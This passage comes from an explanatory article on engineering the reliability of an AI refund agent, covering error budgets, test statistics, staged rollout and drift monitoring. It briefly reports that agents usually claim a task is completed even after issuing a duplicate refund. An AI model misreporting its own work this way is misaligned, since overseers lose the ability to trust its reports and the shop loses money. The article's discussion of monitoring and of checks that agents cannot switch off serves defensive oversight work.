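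In Li's experiment, asking an operator seemed to reduce duplicates. The strongest models produced fewer duplicates when a service had no way to look up past actions (13%) than when it had one (28% to 31%). Without a lookup, the agents asked a simulated operator in 87% of cases, and the operator always knew what had happened. Real staff would need access to the payment records to do as well. Added safety software can discourage agents from asking. When such software announced that it would check before any repeat, the share of runs with slow requests in which GPT-6 Sol asked the operator fell from 12% to 3%, and duplicates in those runs rose from 50% to 71%.

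A person's approval has to apply to a specific call. If the employee approves $54.04 to the credit card, the application should execute that saved call without asking the model to write it again, and record that the approval has been used. Zheng and colleagues surveyed user reports about 12 agent frameworks and found complaints that tools had run a second time after a user approved them or a paused run resumed.

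## Setting reliability targets, testing releases and monitoring in service

Idempotency keys, validation and approvals make a bad refund less likely, but the shop still has to decide whether its agent is reliable enough to release, and it needs a way to notice if that changes. Pan and colleagues adapt the methods that reliability engineers use for machines and conventional software. They begin with a reliability case, a written argument that states a claim and the evidence for it, and they recommend writing it before giving a system more autonomy. For the refund agent it could look like this:

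| Element | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | File the return that the policy allows, after the customer agrees |
| Operating envelope | Chats in English about delivered orders, with the current model, prompt, tools and policy |
| Failure | A wrong item, amount or account; a payment without consent; refusal of a valid return; any other change to the records |
| Metrics | Failures per 1,000 requests, with severe failures counted separately |
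| Evidence | Repeated tests in a simulated shop, then audits of live requests |
| Monitoring | Daily test tasks and comparison with payment records |
| Expiry | A change of model, prompt, tools or data, or a new kind of request |

The last row is the hardest to follow. Pan and colleagues want engineers to document every change and retest the parts it affects, but those parts are hard to identify in a language model. A new sentence in the prompt can shift the logits of every later token, and Anthropic's instruction to write shorter replies caused harm that weeks of testing had missed. The shop can safely skip retesting only for the steps that run as ordinary code.

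Two of their rules for counting failures need care. The first counts it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. This is sensible, but an agent that handed over every case would count as perfectly reliable, so the shop also needs a limit on handovers, say 10% of requests. The second counts a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, though they concede that a fluent chain of thought can be a justification made up afterwards. For refunds, a definition of failure based on consent, actions and final records is easier to apply, because a program can check most of it.

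### Three ways to fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table that engineers fill in before release. It lists the ways a system could fail and, for each one, the cause, the sign that would reveal it, the harm and the control.

| Failure | Cause | Detection signal | Severity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis gets two refunds | A slow payment request arrives after the agent has sent another | Two payments for one item in the bank's records | High, because the shop may not recover the money | The application stores one key per refund and attaches it to every attempt |
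| The refund goes to her gift card | The model enters a valid account that she did not choose | The account in the call differs from the one she confirmed | Medium, because staff can correct it once they notice | The application saves her choice and rejects any other account |
| The agent refuses a valid return | It retrieves last year's policy | More refusals than usual, and refusals that cite an old version | Low for one customer, high if it affects everyone | Staff remove old versions, and code checks the policy's date |

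Pan and colleagues sort causes into four levels: technical components, the agent's loop of steps, its behaviour, and the surrounding network and organisation. One failure can involve several levels. In the policy example, the search tool returned a document that matched the query and the model summarised it correctly, but the document was outdated and nobody had withdrawn it. Testing the search tool and the model separately would reveal no fault. The remedy is at the organisational level, in the procedure for replacing a policy.

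The detection column is as important as the controls. Agents usually report a task as completed even after a duplicate refund, so detecting duplicates requires the bank's records.

### Targets and error budgets

A service level objective is a numerical target for how often a service must perform correctly over a stated period. Suppose the shop's target is to handle 99% of return requests correctly over 30 days. At 1,000 requests a day, that allows 300 failures, or an average of 10 a day. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. If a new release causes 60 failures a day, it uses the budget at six times the sustainable rate and would use up a full budget in five days.

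The shop can use the budget to balance improvements against caution. While plenty remains, the developers can release changes. When it runs out, they stop adding features and work only on reliability until the rate recovers. This rule works best if they agree on it before anyone has a favourite feature waiting to be released.

But the 300 allowed failures could be slightly late replies or payments to strangers. They could also all affect the same customers. If 1% of requests are exchanges, the agent could fail every exchange and still meet the target.

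Multiplying the frequency of harm by its average severity can still give rare, serious harm the same score as frequent, minor harm. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score this way, weighting minor violations at 0.25 and serious ones at 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and an agent that does serious harm in 1% both score 0.99. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. They point to aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, regardless of how the average flight performs. The shop could likewise allow at most one duplicate refund per 10,000 requests and stop the agent after a single payment without consent.

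Measuring whether a system meets a reliability target is harder than setting the target. A web server can detect that it has returned an error, but a refund agent that misreads a message produces no such signal. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists the lack of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring. Labels arrive late, cost money or never arrive. Complaints are a poor substitute because, as one participant in NIST's workshops noted, the users who answer automatic surveys are mostly unhappy ones.

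The shop can instead have staff check a random sample of requests. If they review 50 a day, they see 1,500 in a month. If 15 of those are failures, the estimated failure rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%, so the actual number of failures that month could be anywhere from roughly 170 to 490. A sample this size is enough to show that failures far exceeded the error budget, but not whether the shop narrowly met its target.

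### How many clean runs support a claim

Before release there are no live requests to audit, so the shop has to rely on tests. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that $p$ is below 1% at 95% confidence, the shop needs enough runs that an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

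$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of runs takes 299 test runs with no failures. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 473 runs, and if two fail, it rises to 628. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion as the target rate falls, to 2,995 runs with no failures for a rate below 0.1% and 29,956 for a rate below 0.01%.

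An agent that is comfortably within the limit can also fail the test. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Adjusting a few words and running the test again after each failed attempt makes a false pass more likely. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, so a pass on the fifth attempt no longer supports the claim at 95% confidence. The shop should fix the number of runs and the permitted failures in advance, and use fresh tasks after a repair.

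#### Runs that resemble one another

The calculation assumes independent runs drawn from the requests that the agent will actually receive. Suppose the 299 runs consist of 23 tasks repeated 13 times each. If the task alone determines whether the agent succeeds, the repeats add nothing and the shop has 23 observations. These support only a failure rate below 12%. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task, the 299 runs are worth about

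$$\frac{299}{1 + 12 \times 0.1} = 136$$

independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2.2%. Running 299 different tasks once each avoids this problem. It doesn't remove conditions that all the runs share. If the shop does all its testing on a quiet Sunday, it learns nothing about a fault that appears only in large batches.

Calculations that combine component error rates can also be wrong when the components' failures are related. If an agent files a wrong refund 1% of the time and a second agent misses 10% of wrong refunds, multiplying gives a final error rate of 0.1%. But if the second agent runs on the same model and misreads the same messages, it might miss half of the wrong refunds, making the final rate 0.5%. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. They cite experiments in which agents built on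 the same model often failed together.

#### Requests outside the envelope

Suppose all 299 runs were simple returns and the shop then lets the agent handle exchanges, which make up 20% of requests. If exchanges fail 10% of the time, they alone bring the overall failure rate to 2%. The original test result was valid, but only for returns. Similarly, an old model's clean runs don't count toward a new model's total.

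Ordinary runs are also an inefficient way to find rare faults. If one payment request in 500 is slow enough that it can cause a duplicate refund, there is a 55% chance that none of the 299 runs includes one. Reliability engineers solve this with accelerated testing, which creates difficult conditions on purpose. Pan and colleagues describe three forms, which increase the number of task cycles, corrupt the inputs, or disturb the environment with faults such as timeouts. The shop could slow the payment request in 100 extra runs. If 10 of them end in a duplicate refund, slow requests produce duplicates in about 10% × 1/500, or 0.02%, of ordinary requests. This calculation requires the rate of slow requests, which only service records can supply.

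### Releasing a change

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so the shop has to record and pin the exact model version, prompt, tool descriptions, decoding settings, returns policy and version of its own software. Pinning the model version does not stop the provider from changing its serving system, so the shop also needs monitoring. Providers eventually retire old versions, so it needs a tested replacement too.

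Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Conventional programs often compare the new output with a saved one, but an agent's wording varies even when nothing has changed. Tests for the water bottle should instead assert that:

- Davis agreed before the agent called the return tool;
- the order's status is "return requested";
- the call named the bottle and her credit card;
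- the payment service recorded one refund of $54.04;
- no other record changed.

These assertions allow the agent to look up the order and the customer in either sequence, but not to skip Davis's consent.

Even with good assertions, developers should not block a release for just any failed test. If a suite has 100 tasks and an unchanged agent succeeds on each with a probability of 98%, it passes the whole suite only 13% of the time. Developers who demanded a perfect result would reject most harmless releases or, more likely, rerun the suite until it passed. For ordinary failures, it makes more sense to run the old and new versions repeatedly and compare their success rates. Rules that code enforces, such as one payment per item, should hold on every run, and a single breach should block the release.

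NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives draft guidance for this kind of automatic test. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It also acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. One limitation is that test authors write differently from customers.

#### Shadow traffic and gradual rollout

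The shop can test a new version on real messages without letting it act. In this method, called shadow traffic, the current agent serves the customer while the new one receives a copy of the conversation and only proposes tool calls. Software logs the proposals and compares them with what the current agent did. The shop should also run a second copy of the current version this way. If the two copies of the current version disagree on 4% of calls and the new version disagrees with the current one on 7%, most of the disagreement is ordinary variation. Staff can read the 70 or so differing cases a day and judge which version was right.

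Shadow traffic becomes unrealistic once the new agent behaves differently from the old one. If the new agent asks a question that the old one did not, the customer never answers it. The new agent also never sees the result of a payment it proposed. It therefore needs a trial with real customers, starting with a small share of them. Assigning customers to versions at random makes the comparison fair, and keeping each customer on one version prevents the agent from changing halfway through a conversation.

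The size of that share determines which faults the trial is likely to reveal. Suppose the new version has a fault that affects 2% of requests. At 1% of traffic, the new version handles 70 requests in a week, and there is a 24% chance that none of them shows the fault. At 5%, it handles 350, and the chance falls below 0.1%. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 would still have a 70% chance of not appearing in the larger trial. Gradual rollout therefore works well for limiting common faults but often misses rare severe ones, for which the shop depends on its controls.

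Pan and colleagues would limit early use to tasks that a person confirms, and would keep requiring confirmation for irreversible actions until the controls have proved reliable in the field. The shop also needs to be able to return quickly to the previous version.

### Noticing a change in service

The provider, the tools and the customers keep changing after rollout tests end. One way to notice a change is to run fixed probe tasks every day, through the same route as customers' requests but against a copy of the shop's database. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in the results must come from the agent or its surroundings, not the mix of customers.

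Suppose the shop runs 50 probes each morning. They are harder than average requests, and the agent normally fails 2% of them, or one a day. The shop wants to know if this rises to 6%, or three a day. Reacting to every day with three failures would cause constant alarms, since a healthy agent has such a day about once in two weeks. A cumulative sum detector, known as CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. If $x_t$ is the number of failures on day $t$, the score is

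$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 2).$$

The 2 is halfway between the normal average and the higher average the shop wants to detect. On a typical day the score falls or stays at zero, but after a change it tends to rise by one a day. If five days bring 1, 3, 2, 4 and 3 failures, the score goes 0, 1, 1, 3, 4. With a threshold of 4, the alarm sounds on the fifth day.

Assuming independent failures and a score that starts at zero, the choice of threshold has these effects:

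| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 167 days | 3.4 days |
| 4 | 620 days | 4.4 days |
| 5 | 2,290 days | 5.4 days |

Each step up in the threshold delays detection by a day and makes false alarms almost four times rarer. A simpler rule, which triggers an alarm on any single day with six or more failures, gives a false alarm about every 2,090 days. This is similar to the threshold of 5, but the simpler rule takes 13 days on average to detect the rise.

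The best threshold depends on how harmful late detection and false alarms are. If the failure rate in live service rises from 1% to 3%, in proportion to the rise on the probes, the shop has 20 extra failures a day. A threshold of 3 instead of 4 catches the change a day earlier and prevents about 20 failures, but causes 1.6 more false alarms a year. If one such change happens each year, the lower threshold is better as long as investigating a false alarm is less harmful than about 12 failed requests.

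Smaller changes take much longer to detect. With a threshold of 4, a rise from 2% to 3% goes unnoticed for 55 days on average. More probes would shorten the delay, but they cost money. If failures come in clusters, for example when a busy server makes several probes fail on the same morning, false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows. The shop should therefore try the detector on several weeks of normal results before relying on the threshold.

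#### What fixed probes cannot see

The probes stay the same even when customers' requests change. If the shop begins selling furniture and customers ask about collecting a sofa, 50 perfect results each morning don't show whether the agent can handle those requests. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring statistical shifts in the inputs, tool errors, unusual sequences of calls, handovers and cases in which staff overrule the agent. None of these proves that the agent is failing. A rise in handovers, for example, could mean that the agent has become worse or more careful.

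Practitioners have not settled how to set such alarms. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the workshops asked how to establish baselines, how far a measure may deviate before someone acts, and what to do after detecting an anomaly. Teams can address the last question by deciding on their responses in advance. Pan and colleagues suggest responses that grow with severity, from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system. For actions that could do serious harm, a check that the agent cannot switch off has to run before the action, because a daily probe can detect a bad trend but cannot stop an individual wrong payment.

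### Recording failures and checking repairs

Reliability engineers handle failures with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). They record each failure, find its cause, make a repair and check whether that kind of failure becomes rarer. Pan and colleagues count a new prompt, a retrained model or a narrower permission as a repair, like a new part in a machine.

For Davis's duplicate refund, the record should contain the conversation, every tool call and result, the versions in use, the permissions checked, the harm and the repair. A description of the incident alone is rarely enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a 2026 workshop that varying outputs can make incidents hard to reproduce. Several companies may also hold parts of the record, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed systems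 as a separate barrier. Once the shop has saved the case, it can add it to the regression tests.

A count of failures means little without a measure of use. If an agent made 40 wrong tool calls out of 120,000 in May and 60 out of 360,000 in June, the count rose by half while the rate fell by half. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars in California, whose operators had to report miles driven and disengagements (exits from autonomous mode). Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Waymo's rate was about one seventh of Zoox's, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.593.

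The denominator of a failure rate has to suit the failure. Wrong refunds are better counted per refund request, and tool timeouts per tool call. If an update makes the refund agent look up every order twice, the number of wrong refunds per tool call falls, although just as many customers get wrong refunds.

Even a proper rate can mislead if events cluster. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, and a standard calculation made this look like weak evidence of improvement. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After Pan and colleagues corrected for that, the trend was indistinguishable from no change. Cruise's fall of 7% a month and Pony AI's of 14% survived the same correction. (A disengagement is not an accident, so none of these figures measures crashes.)

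The shop should be similarly cautious with small numbers. Suppose it issued 12 duplicate refunds in the 30,000 requests before a repair and 5 in the 30,000 after it. If the repair did nothing, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 7% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the shop should keep counting before it concludes that the repair worked.

Public collections of AI incidents cannot supply the missing rates because they describe what went wrong but not how many systems ran without trouble. Rao and colleagues add that the databases use different criteria, that cases depend heavily on news coverage, and that companies have little incentive to report. The collections are still useful for finding failure modes to add to the FMEA table.

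### NIST guidance in late 2026

US organisations often look to NIST for a common method, but most of its relevant work is voluntary, unfinished or both. The broadest document, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is voluntary and, according to the notice on it, under revision. Its four functions are to govern, map, measure and manage risks. Pan and colleagues use it for the organisational side of their programme, such as deciding who may approve a change. In 2025 the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which affects the definition of reliability.

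More specific guidance is at an earlier stage:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft of January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| AI 800-4 | Obstacles to monitoring AI in service | Published in March 2026 as a survey of problems |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an evaluation for a particular use | Draft of August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |
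| IR 8621 | Managing AI incidents | Workshop report, published in November 2026 |

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces AI 200-2, a draft four-stage method for organisations to assemble their own assessments from separate tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method could help the shop organise its evidence, but the shop would still have to choose its own limits. In an earlier outline for a possible international standard, NIST said it did not expect to prescribe particular methods because they were changing so quickly.

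The newest work is on incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the views of more than 400 participants and lists an update of SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, as future work. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. That would matter for the refund agent, because it can make a duplicate payment without any security breach, and a procedure for intrusions would not cover that.

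### How well the older methods fit

Pan and colleagues argue that engineers can begin without new statistical methods. The objection is that classical methods suit stable components with known failure modes, such as bearings, whereas an agent may change every month and fail in ways nobody has listed.

If the shop changes its agent every week and repeats the 299-run test each time, it needs about 15,500 runs a year, which is feasible with a simulated shop and automatic checks. To support a failure rate below 0.01%, it would need nearly 1.6 million runs a year. The old tests therefore remain practical for modest claims, but frequent changes make strict ones impractical to support unless most of the protection comes from parts that do not change, such as the code that limits payments.

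Unknown failures weaken the FMEA table more than the rest of the programme. Nobody would have written "a compiler drops the most probable token" in the shop's table. But whether the fault is in the model, the prompt or the chip, a comparison with the bank's records finds a wrong refund, and a cap of $54.04 on the bottle's refund stops an overpayment. These measures work because a refund agent has only a few consequential actions, which the shop can list even when it cannot list the causes of failure. The objection is much stronger for an agent that can run any command on a company's computers, because no short list covers its consequential actions.

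The self-driving data partly support Pan and colleagues, because the statistical methods gave sensible results for AI systems even while their makers kept improving them. But those results relied on two years of reported events and mileage. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable public record exists for AI agents, and that most of the agent studies they cite are preprints that used simulated tasks or artificial faults. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured how much their recommended controls for agents improve reliability in the field. Operators can start collecting their own records now if they log successful requests as well as failures.
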